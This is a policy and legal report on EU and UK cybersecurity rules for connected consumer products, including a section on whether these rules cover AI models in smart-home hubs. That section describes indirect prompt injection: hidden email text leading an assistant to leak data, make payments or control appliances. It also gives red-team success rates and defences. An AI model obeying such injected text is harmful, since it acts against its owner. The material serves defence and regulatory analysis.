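The EU's Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 governs products that use radio waves, including anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Several of its requirements apply only to the types of equipment for which the European Commission activates them. The Commission activated three of these for connected devices in 2022, and they took effect in August 2025, a year later than planned.

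Under these requirements, a device that connects to the internet must not harm the network and must protect personal data and privacy. The privacy rule also covers toys, baby monitors and wearables that never go online. A device that lets its owner transfer money must also include protection against fraud. The fraud rule applies to the home hub because it uses Wi-Fi and can make payments. The rule addresses the loss of the €15,000 sent to a fraudster, which strict liability doesn't cover, but it gives the resident no claim for compensation.

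The EN 18031 series of European standards turns the three requirements into tests. A manufacturer that follows the standards in full can assess its own product. Otherwise, an independent body must assess it. The Commission accepted the standards in January 2025 with limits. For example, a manufacturer can't rely on them alone if its product lets the owner go without a password.

The radio rules don't cover devices that connect only by cable or apps sold separately from a device. The Cyber Resilience Act covers both. According to its recitals, the Commission is expected to repeal or amend the radio rules so that manufacturers don't face two sets of requirements.

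### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, unlike the Product Liability Directive, which each country must first adopt. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software whose expected use involves a connection to another device or a network. It excludes cars, medical devices and aircraft, which have their own rules.

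The act also covers *remote data processing* if the manufacturer designed the software, or had someone design it on its behalf, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. For example, it covers a smart-home company's cloud service that lets owners control their heating from work. It doesn't cover websites unrelated to how the product functions, or cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. This second exclusion makes it uncertain whether the act covers a rented AI model.

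Under the recitals, a free app still counts as commercial, and so can be covered by the act, if its maker earns money from it in other ways or requires users' personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Open-source software falls outside the act if its maker doesn't monetise it, and individual volunteers who contribute code have no duties. Foundations and companies that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use are *stewards*, with lighter obligations.

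Member states can't add their own cybersecurity requirements for selling a product that complies with the act. But buyers such as hospitals and hotel chains can insist on stricter security than the law requires, and so can governments when they buy equipment.

### Designing around risk

The manufacturer's central duty is to assess the product's cybersecurity risks. The manufacturer has to consider what the product is for, how people can be expected to use it, what it must protect and how long it will stay in use. It must apply the results at every stage from planning to maintenance, record them and keep them up to date.

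Annex I of the act then lists 13 properties that the product must have if the assessment shows they apply. A manufacturer that leaves one out must justify this in its technical documentation. The product must reach the market without *known exploitable vulnerabilities*, which are flaws that an attacker could use in practice. Its default settings must be secure, and it must be able to receive security updates, which should normally install automatically unless the owner opts out. Other properties cover access controls, encryption, collecting no more data than the product needs, and letting the owner permanently erase data.

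These requirements can tighten without a change in the law. For encryption, the act names no algorithm and requires "state of the art" methods. Stanislavova (2026) reports in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that around the start of December 2026 the US National Security Agency and eight large technology companies urged organisations to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A camera designed in 2025 may therefore need stronger encryption by the time the act fully applies.

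One of the 13 items protects people other than the product's user by requiring the product to minimise its harmful effects on other devices and networks, the danger that the Mirai botnet exposed.

The act also requires the product to record relevant internal activity, such as access to its data and functions, unless the user opts out. This affects what evidence survives an accident. A hub without this function may breach the act, but after a fire the breach would probably not trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect, because a log doesn't prevent fires.

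### After the sale

Throughout the support period, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly, maintain a vulnerability disclosure policy and supply free security updates. Where technically feasible, it must send security fixes separately from new features, so that owners can install a fix without accepting a redesigned assistant. The Product Liability Directive doesn't require updates.

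The manufacturer also has to keep a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable inventory of the product's components. It must list at least the components the product uses directly, but not necessarily the ones those components rely on. When researchers find a vulnerability in widely used code, a company can search its inventory in minutes to see which products are affected. The company doesn't have to publish the inventory, but regulators can ask for it.

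The support period must reflect how long people can reasonably be expected to use the product. It must last at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A door lock that people keep for ten years may need longer support. At the time of purchase, the buyer must be able to see the month and year when support ends.

A company that is closing down and can no longer comply must warn the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. Embodied warned the owners of its Moxie robots before closing, without this law requiring it. The act doesn't require anyone else to take over updates or keep the servers running.

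### Who checks the product

The amount of checking depends on the product's class. For most products, including ordinary apps, the manufacturer does its own assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU rules.

*Important* products fall into two classes. Class I includes smart-home virtual assistants, security cameras, smart locks, baby monitors and internet-connected toys that can talk, film or track a child's location. The home hub and the Kumma bear would both be in Class I. Class I manufacturers may assess their own products only if they fully apply a recognised standard or an equivalent certification scheme. If no suitable standard is ready in time, they will need an independent body to do the assessment. Class II products, such as firewalls, always need outside assessment. Smart cards and a few other *critical* products face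 the strictest rules, and the Commission can require a European security certificate for them.

Stanislavova reports that since June 2026 member states have been designating the authorities that approve these independent bodies, and that the Commission wants enough bodies in place by 11 December 2026. A shortage would most affect makers of talking toys and home hubs that can't use self-assessment.

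Fines come in three tiers. The highest, shown in the table above, applies to breaches of the security requirements and of the manufacturer's main duties. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €10m or 2% of turnover, and misleading an authority carries up to €5m or 1%. Actual fines may be far below these limits. In the earlier hub example, if the fine were only €3m, it would have to be 67% likely, rather than 13%, for the security measure to be worthwhile.

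National authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a product. Approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches, because the act is on the EU's list of laws that such groups may enforce.

### The reporting duty

The act's reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. An *actively exploited vulnerability* is a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in someone's system without permission. A flaw that researchers demonstrate only on their own accounts, as Nassi and colleagues did, doesn't count. A *severe incident* is one that seriously affects the product's security, such as an intruder planting malicious code in its updates.

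ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the reporting deadlines. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification, with a first assessment, within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the fuller notification.

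The deadline for a final report on a vulnerability depends on the manufacturer finding a remedy. If it never finds one, the deadline never arrives, though the authorities can ask for interim reports. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where needed, explain how they can protect themselves.

Manufacturers file reports through a single website run by ENISA. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, explains that the manufacturer selects a national computer security incident response team, usually the one in the country where it makes decisions about product security. That team passes the report to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold, and ENISA normally gets a copy immediately. If the manufacturer picks the wrong team, it may have to file again. The first version of the site works only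 in English and can't accept reports from a company's software, so staff must type each one into a form.

Before lawmakers adopted the act, security specialists objected that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers and spies. Partly for that reason, the act allows authorities to delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, and ENISA may at first receive only part of the information.

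The reporting duty extends to products that were on sale before September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A company needn't report exploitation that it knew about before 11 September. The security requirements will apply only to units that reach the market from 11 December 2027 and to older ones that are substantially modified after that date. So the maker of a camera sold in 2024 must report that criminals are exploiting it, but the act doesn't oblige the maker to fix it. The article on fines also doesn't apply until December 2027, so regulators will have little means of enforcing the reporting duty for its first 15 months.

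Germany's government answered a parliamentary inquiry in November about implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act, according to the Bundestag's notice *Umsetzung des „Cyber Resilience Act“* (2026). The German technology news site heise online (2026) described the early results as mixed, with the reporting process running but problems remaining with testing bodies and capacity.

Germany is also late in appointing a supervisor. The Bundestag's interior committee approved the necessary bill on 14 October (*Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung*, 2026). The bill would give the job to the Federal Office for Information Security, with 141 posts (Seyfferth, *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz*, 2026). The timetable for companies has not changed, with full application still set for 11 December 2027 (Stanislavova).

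### One camera under two laws

Suppose a company sells the same home security camera in London and Paris in 2028. The camera sends video to the owner's phone through the company's server. The table shows how each regime would treat several facts about the camera.

| Fact about the camera | UK regime | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit has the same password | Breach | Breach |
| The company gives no way to report flaws | Breach | Breach |
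| Updates end after six months, and the company publishes this | Complies | Breach, since people keep cameras for years |
| The video software has a publicly known flaw that intruders can use | Complies | Breach |
| Any customer can watch another's video by altering a web address | Complies | Breach |
| The company has no inventory of its software | Complies | Breach |

British law requires companies to publish how long they will support a product, but lets them choose the length. This improves security only if buyers compare end dates and reject products with short support, or if companies expect them to. The EU also requires publication, but it limits how short the period can be.

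The password rule is a duty to include a named feature. An inspector can check it by opening two boxes, and an engineer knows exactly what to do. Its weakness is that it deals with one method of attack. The London camera can have an excellent password and still show strangers the owner's living room, because nobody needs the password to exploit the faulty server. (Data protection law may punish that leak, but the product security regime doesn't.)

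The EU's duty to manage risk covers the faulty server because the manufacturer must consider how someone might get at the video, wherever the weak point is. The duty also demands more from a lock maker than from a lamp maker, which partly answers Shavell's objection to a single standard for every company.

A general duty to provide security appropriate to the risk can leave it unclear whether a company has complied. An inspector has to decide whether the company's risk assessment was sound, and two competent experts may disagree. A claimant who wants to use a breach of the duty as proof of a defect faces the same difficulty. It is much easier to show a court that two cameras share a password than that a company's level of security was inappropriate to the risk. The EU act reduces this problem by combining the general duty with specific ones, such as the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities.

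### Labels

Labelling schemes let a company show that its product meets a security standard, usually without banning products that don't. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, launched in 2020, has four levels, shown to shoppers as stars. Companies reach the lower two mainly through their own declarations, and a laboratory tests products for the upper two. Labels are voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need one before sale.

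Japan's scheme, JC-STAR, began in March 2025 and also has four levels. The first sets minimum requirements for all connected products, and manufacturers check their own compliance. The higher levels add requirements for particular types of product, and the top two require an independent evaluation.

The US Cyber Trust Mark has only one level. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio and telecoms, adopted the rules in 2024 for wireless consumer devices. Accredited laboratories would test the products, and a code beside the mark would link to details such as the support period. The White House announced the launch in January 2025, but the commission then investigated UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen to run the scheme, over its links to China. UL Solutions gave up the role in December 2025, before any product carried the mark. A presidential order from June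 2025 still calls for procurement rules that would require, by 4 January 2027, that consumer connected devices sold to the federal government carry the mark.

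## How far do the security duties cover the AI model inside the product?

Lawmakers wrote most device-security rules with passwords, open connections and missing patches in mind. Language models fit these rules poorly because they often run on another company's servers and their best-known weakness, prompt injection, has no complete fix. The UK's three rules don't cover the model, so a hub can comply with all three even if it obeys hidden text in every email it reads. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, but it places the duty on the integrator and usually doesn't count a rented model as part of the product.

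### When is a remote model part of the product?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers remote processing only if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer is responsible for the software's design. A hub needs the remote model that interprets its voice commands, so whether the Act covers that model depends on whether the manufacturer is responsible for the model's design.

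The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (draft, March 2026) interprets that condition narrowly. Another company's software qualifies only if that company built it solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, and the manufacturer owns the result. A service that the supplier sells to many customers doesn't qualify, even in a slightly modified version.

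Two of the draft's examples show which cloud services count as part of a product. An industrial robot sends camera images to a cloud service that calculates where to grip each part. That service belongs to the product because the robot's maker wrote it, even though it runs on rented servers. An e-reader keeps customers' books in a general-purpose storage service, which is not part of the product. The final guidance of 27 July uses the same five worked examples for remote processing, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide to the act. None of the five features a language model. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the act.

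A model rented through an API looks much more like the e-reader's storage than the robot's software. The table applies the draft's reasoning to the common ways of supplying a model.

| How the hub gets its model | Is the model part of the product? |
|---|---|
| Standard model, called over the internet | Probably not |
| Standard model, fine-tuned through the developer's own service | Probably not, because it is still a modified version of the developer's service |
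| Model that the integrator trained, on its own or rented servers | Yes |
| Downloaded weights on servers that the integrator rents | The integrator's software is; the weights resemble a bought-in component |
| Model stored on the device | Yes, as a component |

Even when the model runs outside the product, the draft requires the integrator to treat the service much like a third-party component. The integrator must assess the risks, check the supplier's security and build protections into the hub itself.

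The duties can apply unevenly when a company uses several models. Amazon trains Nova, so Nova is probably part of the product when it answers an Alexa+ customer. If Amazon routes the next question to Anthropic's Claude, that model is probably outside the product. Coverage of a company's own chatbot can also depend on how people use it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application used only through a browser isn't, unless it supports another product. The same model could therefore be covered for people who use the app but not for people who use the browser version.

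Other laws fill some of the gap. The EU's NIS 2 Directive requires larger cloud providers to manage the security of their networks. If a manufacturer's own cloud service is part of its product, both NIS 2 and the Cyber Resilience Act can apply, and the Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, complains that the final guidance leaves this overlap unresolved. For a rented model, the problem is a gap instead of an overlap, because NIS 2 is about keeping intruders out of the developer's servers, and an attacker who hides text in an email never has to enter them. The Product Liability Directive does treat the remote model as a product, so its developer may owe compensation for a defect in the model even though the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't regulate it.

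### A model on the device

A model stored on the hub is part of the product, and the hub as a whole has to meet the security requirements. The integrator can at least test the exact version that customers will use. If that version proves vulnerable, the integrator may need new weights from the developer, and those weights must fit on hardware it chose years earlier.

The developer may also have duties if it sells the model separately for installation. This is less certain if it sells only a file of weights. The act defines software as computer code, which the Commission's draft describes as machine code or source code, and strictly speaking, weights are neither. A developer that also supplies the program needed to run the weights has a weaker argument that the duties don't apply to it.

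The act's open-source exemption requires public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Some model licences restrict use, so many "open" models may not qualify. Stanislavova notes that an integrator that picks a qualifying model doesn't become responsible for the model's own compliance, but it still has to check the model and make its own product comply.

### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

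The Cyber Resilience Act's rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities will apply from December 2027. Indirect prompt injection seems to be such a vulnerability, since it is well known in the industry and attackers can use it in practice. Taken literally, the rule would ban every assistant that reads messages from strangers and can act on them.

Companies already treat some of these weaknesses as vulnerabilities. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that an email with hidden text could make its Copilot office assistant leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft listed the flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers.

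But Microsoft fixed only one route to the data, and Copilot's models can still mistake text for instructions. Security engineers make the same distinction between a general weakness and a specific flaw in ordinary programs. Memory errors are a known type of weakness, and some programming languages make them easy to introduce, but nobody thinks the act bans every program written in those languages. A program breaches the rule when it contains a particular memory error that the maker knows about and an attacker could use.

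The narrower reading is probably better, partly because the rule covers the product and not the model alone. A hub that lights the oven whenever an email contains the right hidden text has a known exploitable vulnerability. If the hub needed the resident's approval to light the oven, it arguably wouldn't have one, at least as far as the oven is concerned, even though the same text could still fool its model. No court can settle the point before the rule starts to apply.

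Even on the narrow reading, the act's general duty to provide security appropriate to the risk still covers the rest. Under the Commission's draft, cost alone doesn't excuse leaving a risk untreated if the product would then fall short of the requirements. If no available measure is good enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's functions or purpose. This is stricter than Hand's formula, which can make it reasonable to omit an expensive precaution. A warning in the manual also can't replace a missing control. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a German security firm's summary, gives the example of manufacturers who tell customers to use a product only on trusted networks instead of adding a login.

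The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a fix comparable to the one for SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model has no such separation. The centre advised companies to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and to reconsider using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

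### How often do the attacks work?

The most useful measure is how often an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test that the security company Gray Swan had developed and run. The test used only very strong attacks.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
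|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

The figures for repeated attempts matter more to a manufacturer, because emails cost nothing to send. If each attempt against Claude had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so some test situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

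In Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on the setting. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted programming environment, none of the 200 attempts worked. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a hub, which has its own tools and reads different material. Newer models have since replaced all the models discussed here, and an integrator would need to repeat the tests on whichever model it uses.

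Reported results can also overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make models break their own rules. Most of these defences had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

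The Cyber Resilience Act requires regular testing throughout the support period. Stanislavova reports that, under the final guidance, manufacturers can't just repeat the same tests at intervals but must also review whether new threats call for new tests. An integrator that only reruns a fixed list of hidden messages every year would probably not meet this requirement.

### What a manufacturer can still do

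The Commission's draft gives a closely similar example, a banking app that includes another company's customer-support chat. An attacker might use the chat to impersonate the bank, so the draft tells the bank to isolate the chat from its core banking features, control the data that passes between them and check the content. Applied to the hub, this advice means designing the product as though a stranger may have written any command from the model.

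Limiting permissions is the most reliable way to do this. If the assistant has no tool for making payments, hidden text can't make it pay anyone. The product loses that function, but an integrator can limit the loss by removing the tool only while the assistant is reading outside material. The resident could still tell the assistant to turn on the oven, but the assistant couldn't turn it on while summarising emails. It also couldn't do some legitimate errands, such as paying a bill that arrived by email.

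A second approach separates untrusted text from the owner's request. Marking the text as untrusted helps a little, but the model can still ignore the marks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) moves the separation outside the model. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a plan. Another model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the facts the plan needs. Ordinary software tracks where each fact came from and blocks any action that breaks a set of rules. The system completed 77% of a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks while enforcing these rules, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It can't stop a false fact in an email from reaching the owner, and somebody has to write the rules.

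Asking for confirmation keeps the functions available but interrupts users, who may also stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming tool Claude Code approved 93% of such requests. Most were presumably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything is a weak check on the rare harmful request. The hub should therefore ask only about heating, locks and money, and state the action plainly ("Turn on the oven now?"). The model shouldn't write the question, because hidden text may influence its wording.

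Logging does not prevent incidents, but it shows which message the assistant read before it acted. It also reduces privacy, because a useful log may contain private messages and conversations. The act lets users opt out of this monitoring.

Security updates only partly protect against prompt injection. An update can close a particular route of attack, as Microsoft's did, or add a new filter, but it generally makes attacks less likely to succeed and doesn't stop them entirely. The integrator also depends on the developer to improve a rented model. The integrator normally has to report vulnerabilities in bought-in components to whoever maintains them, though Addleshaw Goddard notes an exception when the maintainer already knows. Every major developer knows that its models are vulnerable to prompt injection, so a general report would achieve little.

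The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has a similar gap. A flaw that begins in a third-party component is reportable only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The payment websites that Zscaler found would not alone require the hub's integrator to report anything. The reporting deadline starts to run only when the company is reasonably certain of an attack, and it may never find evidence of one in its records.

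### The AI Act's security duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses these attacks more directly. It requires *high-risk* AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected situations. Cybersecurity includes resisting outsiders who try to change the system's use, outputs or performance. The article names manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the general wording covers it.

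Most household assistants are not clearly high-risk. One of the two ways an AI system can qualify is under Article 6(1). The system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need assessment by an outside body. The listed laws include those on toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. Safety components include those whose failure endangers people or property, so a claimant could argue that the hub's assistant is one because it controls an oven. The Cyber Resilience Act isn't on the list, so needing an outside security assessment under that act doesn't make the hub high-risk.

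An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. One listed use, emotion recognition, could cover household products. A companion toy or hub that infers its owner's mood from the sound of their voice would probably be high-risk, while the same device without that feature might not be. Cars mostly fall outside Article 15, as they do outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because vehicle law has its own approval system.

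The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). LexBlog reports that under the draft, Article 6(1) of the AI Act applies whether the AI is built into the product or supplied separately, for example through an update or a remote service. The Cyber Resilience Act differs, so a rented model on a remote server could be part of a high-risk AI system without being part of the product for cybersecurity purposes.

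Where both acts apply, a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires (Springlex, *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, 2024). The company must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The accompanying recital calls for the company's risk assessment to include AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning (planting misleading training data) and adversarial attacks. The recital covers only high-risk systems, but the duty to assess cybersecurity risks applies to every product in scope, so a company selling an ordinary hub would have a weak argument for ignoring these vulnerabilities.

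The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, and one outside body can check both sets of requirements. Products such as the mood-reading hub are an exception. If the AI Act would let the company assess itself but the Cyber Resilience Act requires a stricter check, the stricter check applies to the security requirements. The EU also wants to let companies file a single application for certificates under several laws, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

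The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026 (TechGDPR, *Data protection digest 19 May*, 2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The mood-reading hub will therefore have to meet both sets of duties from that date, but a product that is high-risk under Article 6(1) will be under the Cyber Resilience Act for almost eight months before the high-risk duties apply.

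Since August 2025, the AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models for large-scale dangers and to protect them and their servers adequately. These duties mainly concern theft and catastrophic misuse, and don't require a model to be safe enough to control a product such as an oven.

### Standards for AI security

The legal duties are general, so companies look to technical standards for specific measures. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a voluntary British code from 2025 and has 13 principles, which cover a system from design to disposal. Under the standard, developers must assess threats such as prompt injection and data poisoning, test before release and document their models. Operators must monitor how the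 system behaves.

The ETSI standard is finished, but no law requires companies to follow it. Companies that follow a *harmonised standard*, one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The ETSI standard doesn't give them this presumption. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a separate cybersecurity standard to support Article 15. Delays to such standards were a main reason for postponing the AI Act's dates.

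The Commission had also cited no standards for the Cyber Resilience Act by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). About 41 are planned. Under a revised timetable, the two core standards, on secure development and on handling vulnerabilities, were due by 31 October 2026, and the product-specific standards by 31 December. Until the Commission cites one for virtual assistants, the outside body that assesses a talking hub will have to judge how much resistance to hidden text is enough.

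### When does a new model make a new product?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change after sale is a substantial modification, regardless of its size, if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a feature that keeps users logged in, which takes little code but may expose something new to attackers. Addleshaw Goddard explains that even a security update can qualify if it creates risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for example by changing where data flows.

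No regulator has published a rule for swapping one language model for another. In the closest guidance, its March draft, the Commission says that a major change in a third-party cloud service shouldn't count as a substantial modification, because the manufacturer isn't responsible for that service. The manufacturer may still have to revise its risk assessment, strengthen the product's controls or find another supplier. The table shows how the general test and that passage apply to the hub.

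| Change after sale | Probably a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the rented model | No, on the draft's reasoning |
| The integrator switches to another developer's rented model | Only if this creates risks that its assessment didn't foresee |
| The integrator installs a new model on the device | Only if this creates risks that its assessment didn't foresee |
| The integrator lets the assistant make payments for the first time | Yes, unless the original assessment covered payments |
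| Another company retrains the model on the device and resells the hub | Yes, if security or the intended purpose changes, and that company becomes a manufacturer |

The first and third rows could involve the same new model and the same change in behaviour. The law may treat the change as a new product if it happens on the device and ignore it if it happens on the server, although the resident would notice no difference. The Product Liability Directive doesn't make this distinction, since the integrator remains liable for defects that come from updates it allows.

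A substantial modification requires a fresh assessment, but only of what the change affects. The same limit applies to older products. If the integrator sold a hub in 2026 and adds payments in 2028, it must make only the payment feature comply. It must also reconsider the support period, which doesn't automatically restart.

The AI Act's definition gives companies more room to plan, because a change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider didn't foresee it in the first assessment. A provider whose system keeps learning can describe the expected changes in advance. An integrator can do this for its own updates, but it can hardly do so when a developer replaces the model at short notice. ETSI's standard addresses this problem by requiring developers to treat a major update as a new version, repeat the security tests, and help the companies that use their models evaluate changes,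 for example by offering early access or keeping numbered versions available.

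## Did device-security laws change what manufacturers do?

The duties that come closest to covering an AI model apply from December 2027 or later, so nobody can measure their effect yet. The simpler rules on passwords, flaw reports and support periods have a longer record, especially in the United Kingdom, where they took effect on 29 April 2024. These rules are cheap to follow and easy to check, so if even they changed little, a general duty to resist hidden instructions would be less likely to change much.

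### What would count as evidence

A device-security law can change what a company publishes, what it sells, and how often criminals take over its devices. Anyone can check from a desk whether a security camera's maker publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy. Checking whether each camera has its own password requires buying at least two and setting them up. Measuring whether criminals take over fewer cameras requires counting infected devices across the internet and identifying each one's model and age.

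Most of the evidence is therefore about websites, which are a weak guide to products. A company can publish an excellent policy for reporting security flaws and still ignore every report. A missing policy is more informative, because without one a researcher who finds a flaw has no reliable way to warn the company.

In one yearly count, the share of manufacturers with a policy rose from 24% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. The British law took effect in between, but it can't explain all 17 points, because the share had been rising for years and other countries were preparing similar laws. Measuring the law's effect would require a control group of similar manufacturers that the law didn't cover.

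Romanosky and colleagues could compare American states with and without breach-notification laws because the states adopted them in different years. The same kind of comparison is harder for device-security laws. A company that sells the same doorbell in London and Chicago will often write one vulnerability-disclosure policy for both cities, so the British law also affects the American comparison group.

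Companies also start to comply before a law takes effect. If half of them have already complied when a researcher takes the "before" measurement, a before-and-after comparison misses their changes.

### Weeks before the British deadline

*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examined manufacturers of connected consumer products (the "internet of things", or IoT) between November 2023 and April 2024. The research firms listed 394 manufacturers with products on sale in the UK. They hoped for up to 150 interviews but completed 33, the last on 20 March, less than six weeks before the rules applied. Because so few companies took part, the researchers also checked the websites of 70 manufacturers.

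| Rule | Already met for all products (33 surveyed) | Very or quite likely to meet it on time (33 surveyed) | Website check (70 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared or guessable passwords | 52% | 85% | 32 showed full or partial compliance |
| A public way to report flaws | 58% | 85% | 24 showed evidence of compliance |
| A published support period | 27% | 88% | No clear information for 34 |

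Many companies listed only a web form or a customer helpline as contacts, and the staff who answered often didn't know who handled product security. Others refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply, although the interviewers told them there would be none. Those refusals probably make the survey's compliance figures too high. The website check also suggests that the figure for flaw reporting is too high. It found evidence of compliance at about a third of companies, against 58% in the survey.

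The 33 companies were also geographically unusual. Almost half had their headquarters in the UK, compared with 17% of the 394, and only two were based in Asia, although China alone accounted for 83 of the companies on the list. Even if the 33 had been a random sample, the true password figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

The website check can rarely confirm that each device ships with a different password, and "partial" compliance could mean that the researchers found evidence of only one element of a rule.

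The survey does show that companies were preparing. Of the 33, 30 knew the UK had security rules for connected products, and none said it had no intention of meeting a rule. The gap between what companies had done and what they expected to do was largest for the support-period rule. Manufacturers said that complex global supply chains made it hard to commit to a minimum period, and that the EU's planned requirements differed slightly from the UK's.

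These findings don't measure the law's effect, because the study has no figures from after April 2024 and includes no companies outside the law's scope. DSIT wanted a baseline for later evaluation, but the study came late for that purpose because Parliament had passed the act in December 2022 and some companies had already changed their products in response.

DSIT couldn't quantify the cost of complying. Of the 31 companies that answered, 27 had spent or planned to spend time learning the rules, 21 had taken or would take legal advice, and 16 had paid or would pay for outside testing. They expected to absorb some of the cost and pass the rest on to shops and customers.

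Companies complained mainly about old stock. The British rules cover any product made available to customers after the start date, including units already in a warehouse. Companies said they might have to scrap or recycle these units, or sell them outside the UK. Selling them abroad would improve the British figures by moving the insecure devices to other countries.

### Eight yearly counts

The best evidence of change over time comes from Copper Horse, a British security consultancy that has counted companies' disclosure policies every year since 2018. David Rogers, who runs it, helped write the voluntary British code that the law's rules developed from, so he has a stake in the subject. But Copper Horse publishes its full data, and anyone can check whether a company's policy exists.

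The researchers look up the best-selling connected products at retailers around the world and add the makers to their list. They then check each maker's website for a published policy. Each company counts once, however many devices it sells, and some may sell nothing in the UK. The result describes manufacturers worldwide and doesn't measure UK compliance.

The middle column of the table gives the full series, taken from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) and *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026). The right-hand column extends a straight line fitted to the first five years, all of which came before the British law applied.

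| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | Trend from 2018–2022, continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.70% | 9.5% |
| 2019 | 13.30% | 13.8% |
| 2020 | 18.90% | 18.1% |
| 2021 | 21.60% | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 27.11% | 26.7% |
| 2023 | 23.99% | 31.1% |
| 2024 | 35.59% (163 of 458) | 35.4% |
| 2025 | 40.53% (199 of 491) | 39.7% |

On this comparison, the law had almost no effect. The 2025 figure is less than one point above the old trend, and Panesar and colleagues, who had expected new laws to speed up the rise, describe the latest increase as "not an accelerated trend".

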